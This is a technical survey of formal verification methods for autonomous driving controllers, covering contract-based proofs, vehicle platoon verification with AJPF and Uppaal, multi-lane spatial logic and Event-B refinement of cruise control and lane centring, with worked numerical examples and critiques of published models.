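Liebenwein, Schwarting and colleagues (2017), in *Compositional and contract-based verification for autonomous driving on road networks*, built a library of verified road models, such as intersections and road segments. According to MIT CSAIL, their method generates the contracts that join these models as part of the verification. Any controller that satisfies the controller contracts counts as safe on the network, so a manufacturer can change the controller without verifying each road again. The team certified controllers on parts of Manhattan's road network,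 and Liebenwein added scenarios with several interacting cars in *Contract-based safety verification for autonomous driving*.

Bozga and Sifakis (2024), in *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems*, treat each vehicle as a component with access only to what it can see. They divide driving situations into following a road, merging and crossing. Each vehicle has a free space, a stretch of its route that ends at or before the next vehicle or a sign it must respect. The vehicle must always be able to stop inside its free space. If the free spaces do not overlap and every vehicle stays inside its own, no two vehicles collide. Bozga and Sifakis prove that the driving rules preserve these conditions at every step, for any number of vehicles.

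The merging rule lets a car decide when to merge without communicating with other cars. The car waits at the yield sign until it could complete the merge and an approaching car would still have room to stop. The rule assumes that the approaching car drives at the speed limit. Suppose the limit is 25 metres per second, cars brake at 3.4 metres per second squared and merging takes 4 seconds. The approaching car would travel 100 metres during the merge and need another 92 to stop, so it has to be at least 192 metres away. If the driver's view ends at 150 metres, the rule assumes that a car is just coming into view there. A car that needs 4 seconds to merge would therefore wait forever, even on an empty road, which the theorem allows because it guarantees safety but not progress.

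The rules are also cautious when one car follows another, because the free space ends at the current position of the car ahead, as if that car could stop instantly. A car that travels at 30 metres per second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared therefore needs a gap of 56 metres. The condition of Vakili and colleagues takes account of the leader's speed and requires 31 metres if the leader is travelling at 20 metres per second.

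The theorem assumes conditions that not every road satisfies. Junctions and merges must be far enough apart that a vehicle sees only one at a time, and visibility must not shrink as the vehicle moves, which rules out driving into fog. Speed limits may not rise on the approach to a junction. The control period must be short, at most 200 milliseconds if the lowest speed limit is 5 kilometres per hour. All vehicles must obey the rules, and a separate module must perceive the surroundings correctly.

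The rules control only the speed and assume that a suitable steering angle can be computed from the road's curvature. In the 300-metre bend, they would slow the car to 30 metres per second only if the map contained a speed limit there. The theorem therefore does not cover the interaction between speed and steering. Bozga and Sifakis list integration with trajectory control, a two-dimensional model of the road and tests in simulation as future work.

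### How a faulty controller can pass the proof

A valid proof can still give false confidence if its assumptions are wrong. Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology and the driving software company Zenseact found two ways this can happen while working on an industrial feature that drives a car within its lane. Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2022) describe the feature's design in *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic*. A nominal controller requests an acceleration, and a safety controller replaces the request if it is unsafe. The proof allows the nominal controller to request any acceleration within fixed limits, so that controller could even be a learned system. Only the safety controller needs detailed verification.

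In *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic*, Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues (2022) model a car that must stop before a stationary obstacle. No controller can avoid an obstacle that appears right in front of a moving car, so they assume that the obstacle is always far enough away for the car to stop. On each pass through the control loop, the obstacle gets a new position that meets this assumption. The faulty controller brakes only if full acceleration for one more control period would take the car past the obstacle.

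Suppose the car travels at 20 metres per second, brakes at 8 metres per second squared and has a control period of 0.1 seconds. It needs 25 metres to stop, and the obstacle is exactly 25 metres away. Because the car cannot reach the obstacle within 0.1 seconds, the controller accelerates at 2 metres per second squared. The car is then 23 metres from the obstacle but needs 25.5 metres to stop. At the next pass, the assumption moves the obstacle in the model at least 2.5 metres further away. This repeats at every pass, so the car in the model never hits anything. On a real road, the obstacle would stay where it was, and the car would hit it at more than 21 metres per second.

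The proof succeeds with the invariant "the car has not passed the obstacle". The stronger invariant "the car can still stop before the obstacle" exposes the fault, because it must hold at the end of each pass through the loop, before the model moves the obstacle, and the faulty controller violates it in the first pass. Selvaraj and colleagues prove conditions on the invariant and the assumptions that rule out a successful proof for a model with this error. A longer version, *On proving that an unsafe controller is not proven safe* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2024), shows that an invariant of the required strength describes exactly the states from which some controller can keep the car safe forever. It also applies the conditions to published models of the European Train Control System.

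Contracts between components offer another protection. If the engineer models the obstacle as a component, its guarantee can describe only its own motion. A stationary obstacle guarantees that its position does not change, which does not imply that it is always far enough away for the car to stop. If the controller assumes that it is, the compatibility check fails. The check applies only to connected ports, so it does not cover inputs that the engineer leaves open.

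The other error is to make the assumptions so strict that the controller never has to act. If they allow the car only to brake, for example, even a safety controller that does nothing passes. At the extreme, the tests discard every run, and [α]φ is true whatever φ is.

The water tank model of Lunel and colleagues, as printed, has a mild form of this problem. The controller opens the tap if the level is at most 3.5 and closes it if the level is at least 6.5, with no third option. At a level of 5, both tests fail and the logic discards the run. Since the water may flow for only 0.05 seconds without a control step, no run that starts at this level lasts longer than that. The safety formula is true of these runs but covers almost none of the tank's operation. The controller's contract includes a clause for intermediate levels, so the missing option is probably an oversight. Adding a branch that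 leaves the tap as it is would repair the model. An engineer can look for such gaps by also trying to prove a formula of the form ⟨α⟩φ, for example that from every permitted state some run lasts longer than one control period.

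## How can the whole system be kept in the model while its details are hidden?

A contract proof replaces a component's neighbours with an assumption about them. Whole-system abstraction instead keeps every component and connection in the model and simplifies details irrelevant to the property being verified. This suits components that wait for each other or act together, behaviours that the hybrid-program contracts of Müller and colleagues cannot express. The vehicles in a platoon do both. A professional driver drives the lead vehicle, and the others follow it automatically at short distances and coordinate by radio.

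Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, verified how vehicles join and leave a platoon. Two years later, some of the same researchers added a lane-change controller to the design and tried to reuse as much of the earlier proof as possible.

### The controllers of a platoon vehicle

Each vehicle has three layers of software. The physical engine, written in MATLAB, contains the feedback controllers for speed and steering. An abstraction agent turns the engine's streams of numbers into discrete facts, such as "close enough to the vehicle ahead". A decision-making agent uses these facts and radio messages to choose the next action. The abstraction agent then translates that action into settings for the physical engine.

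The decision-making agent is a program in Gwendolen, a language built around beliefs, goals and plans. A belief is a stored fact that comes from a sensor, a message or an inference rule. A goal is a state the program tries to reach. A plan lists actions for a goal and the beliefs the program must have before it may carry them out. A checker can therefore examine the program's reasons for an action as well as the action itself.

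To join in front of vehicle X, a vehicle asks the leader for permission. The leader tells X to drop back until the gap is about 17 metres, then agrees to the request. The driver of the joining vehicle changes lane by hand. The vehicle's agent then switches on automatic speed control, which brings it closer to the vehicle ahead. When the distance is less than 20 metres, the agent switches on automatic steering and reports this to the leader, which tells X to return to the normal spacing of about 5 metres. To leave, a vehicle asks for permission, increases its gap, returns speed and steering to the driver, changes lane and reports to the leader.

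An interaction failure could occur if the leader sent its agreement too early. The joining vehicle could then move into a gap that was still too small, even though X's speed controller was dropping back exactly as its agent had asked.

### Splitting the proof

A single proof about the whole platoon would need a logic that covers time, beliefs and intentions together. Kamali and colleagues describe such a logic but do not use it for checking. They wanted to verify the agent program itself. AJPF can check that program, but it has no clocks and is far too slow for several vehicles at once. Uppaal handles clocks, but it cannot check the program because it works on timed automata, which are diagrams of states and transitions with clocks attached.

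Their theorem divides the work between the two tools. For a platoon of two vehicles, let the whole system be

S = V₁ || A₁ || C || A₂ || V₂

Here A₁ and A₂ are the agent programs, C is the communication between them, and V₁ and V₂ are the vehicles, including their control systems and surroundings. A prime marks a simplified version. The theorem concerns a property φₐ of the agents' decisions and a property φₜ of the timing, and it has three premises:

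- V₁′ || A₁ || C′ satisfies φₐ
- V₂′ || A₂ || C′ satisfies φₐ
- V₁ || A₁′ || C || A₂′ || V₂ satisfies φₜ

If all three hold, S satisfies both φₐ and φₜ.

To check a decision, the engineer runs the real program against versions of the vehicle and the network that have no clocks. The real network delivers a message within three seconds, but in the untimed network C′ the message may arrive after any delay. The untimed versions therefore over-approximate the real ones, so a program that always decides correctly with them also does so with the real vehicle and network. The other vehicle cannot invalidate this result, because φₐ refers only to an agent's own beliefs, goals and actions, and C′ already covers every message that the other vehicle might send.

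To verify timing, the model keeps every vehicle but replaces each agent A with an automaton A′ that records only the order of the agent's messages and commands. The theorem assumes that the program computes so fast that all delays come from the vehicles and the network. Under this assumption, the replacement leaves the timing unchanged. On a slow processor, the engineer would have to include the program's computing time in the durations of the vehicle's actions.

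The division works only if each formula can be split into parts about timing and parts about the agent's beliefs. "The vehicle finishes within 5 seconds, and the agent believes that it has started" is allowed, because each tool can check its own half. "Within 5 seconds, the agent believes that it has started" is not, because AJPF doesn't model time and the Uppaal model doesn't represent beliefs. Kamali and colleagues found that none of their platoon requirements needed such a formula, but others might, such as a requirement that a follower notice a loss of radio contact within a fixed time. An engineer could give the simplified agent a state that stands for the belief and measure how long the agent takes to reach it, but the result would depend on how well that state matches the belief in the program.

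### What the two tools established

AJPF runs the Gwendolen program through every combination of incoming facts and messages. This is program model checking, which examines the code itself instead of a description of it. The same code controls the vehicles in the racing simulator TORCS, and Kamali and colleagues also tried the system on outdoor rovers.

One of the properties they checked for follower 3 is, in slightly simplified notation:

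□(G joining ∧ ¬B agreement) → □¬D change-lane

Here □ means "always", G marks a goal, B a belief and D an action. If the vehicle wants to join and never believes that the leader has agreed, it never starts to change lane. The formula does not directly cover a vehicle that changes lane first and receives the agreement afterwards. Checking it still catches that fault if the surroundings in the model may always withhold the agreement. The program cannot know whether a message will arrive later, so a program that moved too early would also do so in the run where the agreement never comes, which violates the formula.

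The agent checks took around 12 hours and also covered progress, for example that a vehicle starts its lane change once it has the agreement. All of these results concern what the vehicle does given its beliefs. If the abstraction agent wrongly reports that the vehicle is in the correct lane, the program may switch on automatic control in the wrong lane without violating any of the properties.

The Uppaal model is used to check for coordination errors among a leader and three followers. Each follower consists of an agent automaton and a vehicle automaton. The vehicle automaton takes 20 ± 5 seconds to change lane, 10 ± 5 seconds to adjust its spacing and 10 ± 5 seconds to close up to the vehicle ahead. These times come from an engineers' study. In this model, Uppaal proved that whenever a vehicle has received the leader's agreement, the vehicle behind the gap has already dropped back. Checking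 a single agent could not establish this property, because it involves three vehicles.

Uppaal checked these properties in less than 3 seconds. It also proved that joining takes 50 to 90 seconds and leaving takes 30 to 50. The action times alone add up to 30 to 70 seconds for joining and 20 to 40 for leaving, so the automata presumably contain further waiting times.

The speed of the Uppaal checks depends on automata that Kamali and colleagues built by hand. To connect them to the code, they wrote formulas describing the order of events in each automaton and verified those formulas on the program with AJPF. A safety argument requires that the code do nothing the automaton forbids, and the formulas guarantee this only if they describe the automaton completely. Otherwise, the code may have behaviour that the timing check did not cover. The researchers planned to have AJPF generate the automata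 from the code, which would close this gap.

The verified program also omits two procedures that a platoon needs, one for keeping its vehicles safe through a temporary communication delay and another for dissolving the platoon if the delay persists. Kamali and colleagues left them out because AJPF could not verify any property when they were included. The results therefore do not cover communication delays, when a platoon depends most on coordination between its controllers.

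### Reservations and claims

In the 2016 design, the driver changed lane by hand, and the timing model allowed the manoeuvre to fail. *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (Kamali, Linker and Fisher, 2018) added a controller that decides when the lane change is safe. The controller's design comes from *An Abstract Model for Proving Safety of Multi-Lane Traffic Manoeuvres* (Hilscher, Linker and colleagues), which describes motorway traffic in a spatial logic, a notation for statements about which vehicle occupies which part of the road.

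In this logic, a car's reservation is the stretch of lane it needs to drive safely, which is its own length plus its braking distance. A car that wants to change lane first claims a stretch of the same length on a neighbouring lane, which works like switching on an indicator light. If nothing conflicts with the claim, the car turns it into a reservation and moves over, holding reservations on both lanes until it gives up the old one. The logic leaves the braking distance unspecified, so a proof needs no equations of motion.

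Two formulas express the danger:

cc ≡ ¬∃c: c ≠ ego ∧ ⟨re(ego) ∧ re(c)⟩

pc(c, ego) ≡ c ≠ ego ∧ ⟨cl(ego) ∧ (re(c) ∨ cl(c))⟩

Here ego is the car whose controller evaluates the formula, re and cl stand for reservation and claim, and ⟨φ⟩ means that φ holds somewhere on the stretch of road ego can see. The collision check cc holds when no other car's reservation overlaps ego's, though the text of the 2018 paper gives the opposite condition. The formula pc detects a potential collision, in which ego's claim overlaps another car's reservation or claim. A car may turn its claim into a reservation only when there is no potential collision.

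Checking only reservations would be enough if cars acted strictly one after another, but Bochmann, Hilscher and colleagues point out in *Synthesizing and Verifying Controllers for Multi-Lane Traffic Maneuvers* that real cars can act at the same moment. With only that check, two cars on either side of an empty middle lane could both see that nobody has reserved the space and reserve it at once. Because pc also covers claims, both cars detect the conflict and neither reserves.

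This caution can keep cars from ever changing lane. *Introducing Liveness into Multi-lane Spatial Logic lane change controllers using UPPAAL* (Schwammberger, 2018) checked the original controller with three cars on four lanes, at the same constant speed. Uppaal confirmed in under 4 seconds that reservations never overlap. It also found a run in which two cars endlessly claim the same lane and withdraw without any time passing, so the third car never gets a turn. After Schwammberger required each car to hold its claim for a minimum time and to wait between 1 and 4 time units after a conflict, Uppaal proved that every car eventually changes lane.

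That proof took less than 2.7 seconds for three cars and 1,025 seconds for four. With five cars, Uppaal did not finish within a day. Each extra car adds two automata and a clock, which causes state explosion in a model that still contains positions and lanes.

### Hiding the road from the clock

Kamali and colleagues avoid much of this burden by removing positions and lanes from the timing model. They require some time to pass after every claim, reservation or withdrawal, which rules out endless sequences of actions in zero time. In the Uppaal model, the lane-change controller keeps its clock but records only whether its vehicle holds a claim and whether that vehicle occupies two lanes. A small automaton represents the road. In it, a potential collision lasts for more than an instant and can arise only while some vehicle holds a claim. With a leader and four followers, the checks took about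 as long as before the extension.

The extended system thus has three simplified versions. Each one contains every component, but hides different details.

| Question | Modelled in detail | Simplified | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does each agent decide correctly? | One agent program | Vehicles, messages and lane-change controller, without clocks | AJPF |
| Does the platoon keep its time limits? | Vehicle actions with their durations, messages | Agent programs, lane-change controllers and road | Uppaal |
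| Do the reservations stay apart? | Lane-change controllers and road | Agent programs and vehicle actions, without beliefs or clocks | A general theorem and a short argument |

### Adding a component without starting again

The 2018 paper treats the new controller as a refinement of the model already verified. To count as correct, the refinement must meet its proof obligations. The extended platoon must never deadlock, and joining and leaving must still be possible. The time limits of 50 to 90 and 30 to 50 seconds must remain, and the other parts of the system must not gain new communication.

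Kamali and colleagues checked all but the last obligation with Uppaal. The time limits still hold because the new controller uses time that the old model had already allowed for the manoeuvre. If a lane change may take up to 5 seconds longer than average and the controller waits up to 2 seconds for a free space, 3 seconds of that margin remain for steering. For the last obligation, they observed that the two new message channels connect only the lane-change controller and the continuous controller.

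The researchers argue that the long AJPF checks did not have to run again, because the agent exchanges the same sequences of commands and replies as before. In one place they describe the agent code as unchanged, and in another as reused with minor changes. The difference matters because program model checking applies to the exact code, so any edit, however small, calls for a new run or an argument that the edit cannot affect the verified properties.

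The new safety property is that no two reservations ever overlap. Most of its proof comes from Linker's *Spatial Reasoning about Motorway Traffic Safety with Isabelle/HOL*. Isabelle/HOL is an interactive theorem prover, like KeYmaera X. An interactive prover is a natural choice because *Proof Theory of a Multi-Lane Spatial Logic* (2015) shows that no algorithm can decide every formula in an extended version of the logic.

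Linker's theorem shows that cars' reservations never overlap if three conditions hold: no reservations overlap at the start, cars never create an overlap by driving on or changing speed, and no car turns a claim into a reservation during a potential collision. The proof is by induction over events. Making a claim, withdrawing a claim, or giving up a reservation reserves no new space. The second condition rules out overlaps from driving. A new reservation occupies exactly the space of the earlier claim, which overlapped nothing by the third condition. The theorem holds for any number of cars.

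Kamali and colleagues note that their lane-change controller creates a reservation only after checking for potential collisions. Running other components in parallel adds no behaviours, so the whole platoon also satisfies this condition. They assume the condition for all vehicles outside the platoon.

### Does the argument hold?

The 2018 paper uses two lemmas to transfer results from the simplified models to the full one, but only sketches their proofs. As printed, the lemmas seem to swap the road model R and its abstraction R′. The timing lemma introduces R′ but uses the full road R. The spatial lemma uses R′, which has no reservations, so the property cannot be stated there. Both lemmas make sense if R and R′ are exchanged, and the proof sketch for the timing lemma fits this reading.

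A larger problem is that the timing lemma applies to any "time property". An over-approximation preserves the limits of 50 to 90 seconds, which concern all runs, but not the claim that a vehicle joins in some run. Freedom from deadlock does not carry over automatically either, since the simplified road may allow a step where the real one allows none. So for two of the four proof obligations, Uppaal's result applies only to the simplified platoon.

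The published distances show that this can matter. If a platoon travels at 25 metres per second and its vehicles brake at 8 metres per second squared, each needs about 39 metres to stop. When a vehicle claims a place in a 17-metre gap, its claim extends far past the rear of the vehicle ahead. This is always a potential collision, so the controller aborts. In the timing model, which has no distances, the same vehicle can join.

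The theorem also does not apply when the platoon drives faster than about 9 metres per second (32 kilometres per hour) at its normal spacing of 5 metres, because the reservations then overlap.

Engineers could fix this by shortening the reservation. Linker's proof requires only that the braking distance be positive, so this distance could be what a vehicle needs if the one ahead brakes too, as in the cruise control condition of Vakili and colleagues. The proof would still hold, but "no overlap" would then rule out a collision only if the vehicle ahead stops no more sharply than assumed, which would need a separate proof.

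The approach assumes that all vehicles keep their distance from those in front and behind, and that all follow the lane-change protocol towards the platoon. Neither assumption follows from the platoon model, and a human driver who cuts in without indicating violates the second. These assumptions about other traffic are like those in a contract, although the approach has no contracts between the components inside the platoon.

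Bochmann and colleagues write such conditions as contracts for a car's speed, steering and lane controllers. The speed controller, for instance, must guarantee that the safety distance stays smaller than the distance to the reservation ahead, and it may assume that the lane controller never reserves a space that would make this false. This makes the distance condition an obligation on a particular component, which must still be met for every car on the road.

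Linker also shows how much the theorem depends on sensors. The platoon proof assumes that each car can detect the full reservation of every other car, including its braking distance, but a realistic sensor detects only the other car's body. If a car is 40 metres behind ego in the lane ego wants to enter, travelling at 35 metres per second, it needs about 77 metres to stop. The space between them is therefore already taken, but ego's sensors show free road. Linker proves safety for such sensors too, but each car must then also check the situation from the other cars' point of view, which requires communication. Hilscher and colleagues give this task to a helper, a car behind the gap that confirms there is room and keeps others from entering. Other platoon members could be helpers, but an ordinary car would not respond to the request.

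In *Linking Discrete and Continuous Models, Applied to Traffic Manoeuvrers*, Olderog, Ravn and Wisniewski avoid the communication by assuming the worst case. Their controller uses sensor readings to check that the gap ahead on the new lane exceeds ego's braking distance and that the gap behind exceeds the longest braking distance of any car. It also watches for the indicators of cars that might enter the same lane. They prove that whenever this controller permits a lane change, the abstract one would too, so the spatial safety proof carries over. As a result of the worst-case assumption, cars change lane less often. If the fastest car on the road travels at 50 metres per second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared, ego must have 156 metres of free road behind it, even if the car behind is slow.

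Linker's theorem, like other safety proofs, also holds for cars that never move, as Linker acknowledges.

### Size and cost

The Uppaal results hold for a leader and three followers in the 2016 paper and a leader and four followers in the 2018 paper. Neither paper proves that a longer platoon behaves the same way. The agent checks depend less on size, because each checks one agent against every possible incoming message, and the theorem about reservations covers any number of cars. But verifying the timing of a platoon of eight would need a new run or a separate argument. The 2016 model assumes that the leader handles one request at a time, which makes such an argument plausible but does not replace it.

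Kamali and colleagues concede that their method keeps large parts of the state space that contract methods remove by replacing the other components with their guarantees. But engineers don't have to work out what each component guarantees to its neighbours, and each tool can use its own notation. Kamali and colleagues consider the method practical and say that it scales well when engineers add new aspects, such as space. Their evidence is one extension of one design, which also shows that adding an aspect takes little work only if the other models stay almost unchanged.

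Later studies address some of the omissions. *Towards Formal Analysis of Vehicle Platoons Using Actor Model* uses model checking to test whether a vehicle keeps enough distance, taking into account the vehicles' dynamics and lower and upper limits on the network delay. It reduces the number of states through mathematical analysis. Other work, such as *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021), extends the spatial logic from motorways to junctions. In 2025, *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning* still cited the division between AJPF and Uppaal as an example of how its own planner might gain safety guarantees at design time.

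### Cruise control and lane centring in one model

The 2018 paper notes that Banach and Butler verified their cruise control and lane-centring controllers separately, but not the interactions between them. The platoon models do not cover these interactions either, because they represent automatic speed and steering as switches that an agent turns on, and a lane change as an action that takes a certain time. But the same method can be applied to cruise control and lane centring together.

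To check that steering is active only while cruise control holds a set speed, the engineer needs only the controllers' modes. The model keeps both mode diagrams, with four and five modes, and omits the speed, the steering angle and the deviation from the lane centre. The simplified lane-centring controller may therefore become active at any time, even when the car is not well aligned. This over-approximation has 20 states, which a model checker can search immediately. The checker finds a violation when the driver switches lane centring on and then engages it while cruise control is off.

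If the engineer adds a guard to that event alone, the checker finds the run in which the driver sets a speed, engages lane centring and brakes. After the engineer repairs all six events, the checker visits the remaining 17 states and finds no violation. This result also holds for the versions with differential equations.

Uppaal could also show the effect of a delay between the controllers. If lane centring switches off up to 0.1 seconds after the driver brakes, the original requirement fails, and the engineer can instead check whether steering without a set speed ever lasts longer than 0.1 seconds. The result depends on the assumed delay, just as results from the platoon model depend on its assumed durations. If the real network sometimes takes 0.3 seconds, the model leaves out real behaviour and is no longer an over-approximation.

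The 300-metre bend is harder because the mode model does not include speed and so cannot express the problem. The engineer can add a yes-or-no variable for whether the car is slow enough for the road, which in this bend means at most 30 metres per second. If the variable may change at any moment, the model covers every possible drive, and the checker reports that the car can be too fast while steering is active. This is a real failure for the published pair. But the checker would give the same report for an improved cruise controller that slows down before every bend, because nothing in the model connects braking with speed.

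Kamali and colleagues mention a standard remedy, counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. The engineer starts with a very coarse model, examines each reported failure and adds detail only where the failure could not happen in the full system. Here the missing detail is a rule that a car that starts braking early enough will be slow enough when it reaches the bend. With the gentle braking assumed earlier, the rule holds only if the controller learns of the bend about 95 metres ahead. Uppaal cannot derive this rule from the laws of motion, so the engineer has to prove it elsewhere, for example in KeYmaera X, and add it to the model by hand.

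## What does Event-B refinement prove about a driving controller, and what does it leave out?

In Event-B, engineers plan in advance the detail they will add to a model, rather than adding it only after a checker reports a false failure, as in counterexample-guided abstraction. At each refinement, they prove that the new model, called a machine, does nothing the previous one forbids, so the invariants of the first machine also hold in the last.

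### Machines, events and proof obligations

An Event-B model consists of contexts and machines. A context lists constants and their properties, such as a top speed greater than zero. A machine has variables, invariants and events. Each event has a guard, which must be true for the event to occur, and an action, which changes the variables. An event can also have parameters for values that the model leaves open, such as a sensor reading.

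The Rodin tool generates the proof obligations. The basic one for an event with guard G, parameters p and action E is

I(v) ∧ G(v, p) ∧ v′ = E(v, p) → I(v′)

Here v stands for the variables before the event, v′ for the variables after it and I for the invariants. If the brake event in the cruise model switched the controller off without clearing the set speed, this formula would be false and the proof would fail.

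A refined machine can use new variables w, which the engineer links to the old variables v by a joint invariant J(v, w), also called a gluing invariant. If the abstract event has guard G and the refined event has guard H, the engineer must prove J(v, w) ∧ H(w) → G(v), so that the refined event occurs only when the abstract one could. This obligation is called guard strengthening. The refined action must also produce a result that the abstract action allows, and a new event must leave the abstract variables unchanged.

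New events could still occur forever and prevent the old ones from happening. To rule this out, the engineer marks a new event as convergent and supplies a variant, a quantity that each occurrence reduces and that cannot decrease forever. *pyeb* (2025), which presents a Python implementation of Event-B's refinement rules, also lists ordinary events, which need no proof of convergence, and anticipated events, which postpone that proof to a later refinement. The last obligation, relative deadlock freedom, requires that the refined machine can continue wherever the abstract one could.

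These obligations protect safety better than they protect the driver's access to functions. In the abstract cruise machine, the driver can set a speed whenever the controller is on and no speed is set. The refined event also requires the car's speed to be in the range that cruise control can hold, so outside that range the button does nothing. This restriction is sensible, but guard strengthening would also allow a brake event that works only below 30 metres per second. Relative deadlock freedom, in its usual form, would not expose this fault because it only requires that some event remains possible.

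*Failure divergence refinement for Event-B* (2025) introduces a stricter refinement check and a tool that automates it. In process theory, a failure is a run paired with a set of events that the system may refuse after that run. A controller therefore does not pass if it refuses the brake event where the abstract machine would accept it.

### Adding continuous motion

*Core Hybrid Event-B I*, by Banach, Butler and colleagues, extends Event-B with pliant events, which last for a period of time. Ordinary, instantaneous events are called mode events, and the two kinds alternate. A pliant event can give a differential equation for the motion, or only a constraint on the motion, leaving the equation to a later refinement. While the car moves, the first mode event whose guard becomes true interrupts the motion, and a minimum time must pass between interruptions.

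Refinement keeps real time the same in the abstract and refined machines. *Autonomous System Safety Properties with Multi-Machine Hybrid Event-B* (Banach, 2024) explains that a refined mode event happens at the same moment as its abstract counterpart. A new mode event can split a period of motion in two, and both parts must then refine the pliant event that described the whole period. Motion cannot refine "nothing happens", because the car is always doing something.

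Engineers can also model motion in ordinary Event-B. Butler, Abrial and Banach, in *Modelling and Refining Hybrid Systems in Event-B and Rodin*, represent it as continuous functions over intervals of real time. An event first chooses any suitable function for a whole interval, and later refinements narrow the choice and divide the interval into periodic steps.

### The cruise controller in three machines

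Banach and Butler develop the cruise controller in three machines. The table shows what each machine allows while the controller holds a set speed v_set and the car's speed v is within a tolerance Δ of v_set.

| Machine | Permitted motion | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| Modes only | Any, since speed is not yet a variable | How the car moves |
| Bounded motion | \|v − v_set\| ≤ Δ and acceleration at most A in size | How the controller keeps within the bounds |
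| Control law | Dv = −C·(v − v_set) | The value of the constant C |

The second machine must also handle a car whose speed is outside the tolerance, for example after the driver has used the accelerator. Banach and Butler add one pliant event that speeds the car up at a roughly constant rate and another that slows it down. The guards of the three pliant events together cover every speed, as relative deadlock freedom requires.

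A constant acceleration would eventually take the car past its top speed, so a new mode event, ResumeCruise, ends the ramp once the car is within Δ of the set speed. The event can occur only when a flag is true, and it sets the flag to false. The flag serves as the variant, which shows that the event cannot repeat forever.

In the third machine, D stands for the rate of change over time, and the difference between the two speeds, w = v − v_set, shrinks as w(t) = w(0)·e^(−Ct). To show that this motion refines the second machine, the engineer has to check both bounds:

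- The difference never grows, so |w(t)| ≤ |w(0)| ≤ Δ.
- The acceleration is −C·w(t), so its size is at most C·|w(0)| ≤ C·Δ.

The second bound holds for every permitted start if C·Δ ≤ A. Banach and Butler require only a "suitable" C, and this inequality makes the requirement explicit. If the tolerance Δ is 1 metre per second and the maximum acceleration A is 0.5 metres per second squared, C can be at most 0.5 per second. At that value, a difference of 1 metre per second falls to about 0.37 metres per second after two seconds.

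The proof assumes that the car achieves exactly the acceleration the controller commands. On an uphill slope, gravity reduces the acceleration by a constant h, and the speed settles h/C below the set speed. On a 3 per cent slope, h is about 0.29 metres per second squared, so with C = 0.5 the car settles about 0.6 metres per second too slow, which is within the tolerance. On a 6 per cent slope, the shortfall is about 1.2 metres per second, which exceeds the tolerance even though the refinement is correct. Banach and Butler say that feedback makes the design robust against some imprecision, but their model does not quantify how much.

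### A ramp that does not end

Banach and Butler checked a discrete approximation of the second machine in Rodin. They replaced the steady cruise with an event that changes nothing, and each ramp with an event that jumps straight to a speed within the tolerance. Checking an earlier version exposed an inconsistent sign in the constant for slowing down.

However, the replacement assumes that every ramp ends. In the published machine, only the event for releasing the accelerator outside the tolerance sets the flag that ResumeCruise needs. The driver can also raise the set speed in small steps with a button, but that event leaves the flag unchanged. Suppose the tolerance is 1 metre per second, each press adds 0.5, and the driver presses the button three times quickly. The set speed is about 1.5 above the car's speed, so the ramp starts. When the car comes within the tolerance, the flag is still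 false, so ResumeCruise cannot occur and the car keeps accelerating until the driver intervenes or the car reaches its top speed.

Setting the flag whenever a press takes the set speed outside the tolerance would fix the model. A proof of the real ramp should have exposed the error, because uninterrupted acceleration violates the invariant that limits the car to its top speed.

### A road that the controller does not control

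The lane-centring model has only two machines. In the first, a driver's request for lane centring to take over can succeed or fail, and the model doesn't specify which. The second determines the outcome by checking whether the steering angle θ and the deviation d are within tolerance. The guards of the two outcomes together still cover every case, so every request has an outcome.

The control law, Dθ = −C·(θ − θ_T) − K·d, looks like the one for cruise control, but its solution contains an integral over the whole history of the target angle θ_T and the deviation d:

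θ(t) = θ(0)·e^(−Ct) + ∫₀ᵗ e^(−C(t−s))·[C·θ_T(s) − K·d(s)] ds

The set speed stays constant until the driver changes it, whereas the target angle θ_T and d change with the road. If θ_T rises at a constant rate r while d is zero, the steering angle ends up r/C behind it. The model limits the size of θ_T but not its rate of change, so there is no guarantee that the steering angle stays within a fixed tolerance of θ_T. Limiting r would make that tolerance provable, but not the one for d, because no equation in the model connects the steering angle to the car's position in the lane.

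Banach and Butler argue that both tolerances would be invariants if θ_T and d were constant, but this also requires K·Δd ≤ C·Δθ. With a constant d, the steering angle settles at θ_T − (K/C)·d, which would otherwise fall outside the tolerance Δθ for some permitted deviations.

In the model, the emergency event switches lane centring off at the exact instant a tolerance is violated, but a real controller checks the tolerance only once per cycle. A car drifting sideways at 0.5 metres per second moves 1.5 centimetres in a 0.03-second cycle, so a real controller needs a slightly tighter limit to give the same guarantee.

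Prebet and Platzer use differential dynamic logic, not Event-B, to carry a safety proof from one controller model to another for a car that must not pass a given point. The first model returns control to the car's program exactly at that point. Through a series of refinements, they replace it with a controller that runs at least once every T seconds. The last step needs a new proof that, after each decision, the car cannot pass the point within T seconds. At 30 metres per second and T = 0.03, the controller has to act at least 0.9 metres earlier than in the first model.

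Banach and Butler proposed extending Rodin to give Hybrid Event-B its own proof tool. The existing provers would handle the discrete proof obligations, and Mathematica would handle the continuous ones, as in KeYmaera. Because outsiders cannot inspect Mathematica's reasoning, Banach and Butler suggested building up open proof rules in Rodin for the most critical systems.

### Both controllers in one model

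Kamali and colleagues are right that the two papers leave out the interaction between the controllers, but this was a modelling choice. Refinement can cover such an interaction if the model contains both controllers.

Banach, Butler and colleagues, in *Core Hybrid Event-B II*, provide the means. A construct called an interface holds variables that several machines share, together with their invariants and starting values. An invariant that crosses from one interface to another must have the form U → V, where U uses only variables of one interface and V only variables of the other. The requirement that steering be active only while cruise control holds a set speed fits this form:

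lane centring is active → cruise control is on and has a set speed

Once the engineer moves the two controllers' modes into interfaces and adds this invariant, every event that changes either mode must preserve the invariant. Six proof obligations then fail, one for each event that the earlier repair changed. The engineer finds all six without having to think of the run in which the driver brakes.

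To switch both controllers at once, the engineer can synchronise events in different machines, so that they occur together and only when all their guards hold. This introduces a new fault if the engineer pairs the brake event with an event that ends active steering, because the pair cannot occur while steering is off and cruise control then does not respond to the brake. The notation also lets the engineer add an alternative event to the pairing, one that occurs when steering is off and does nothing.

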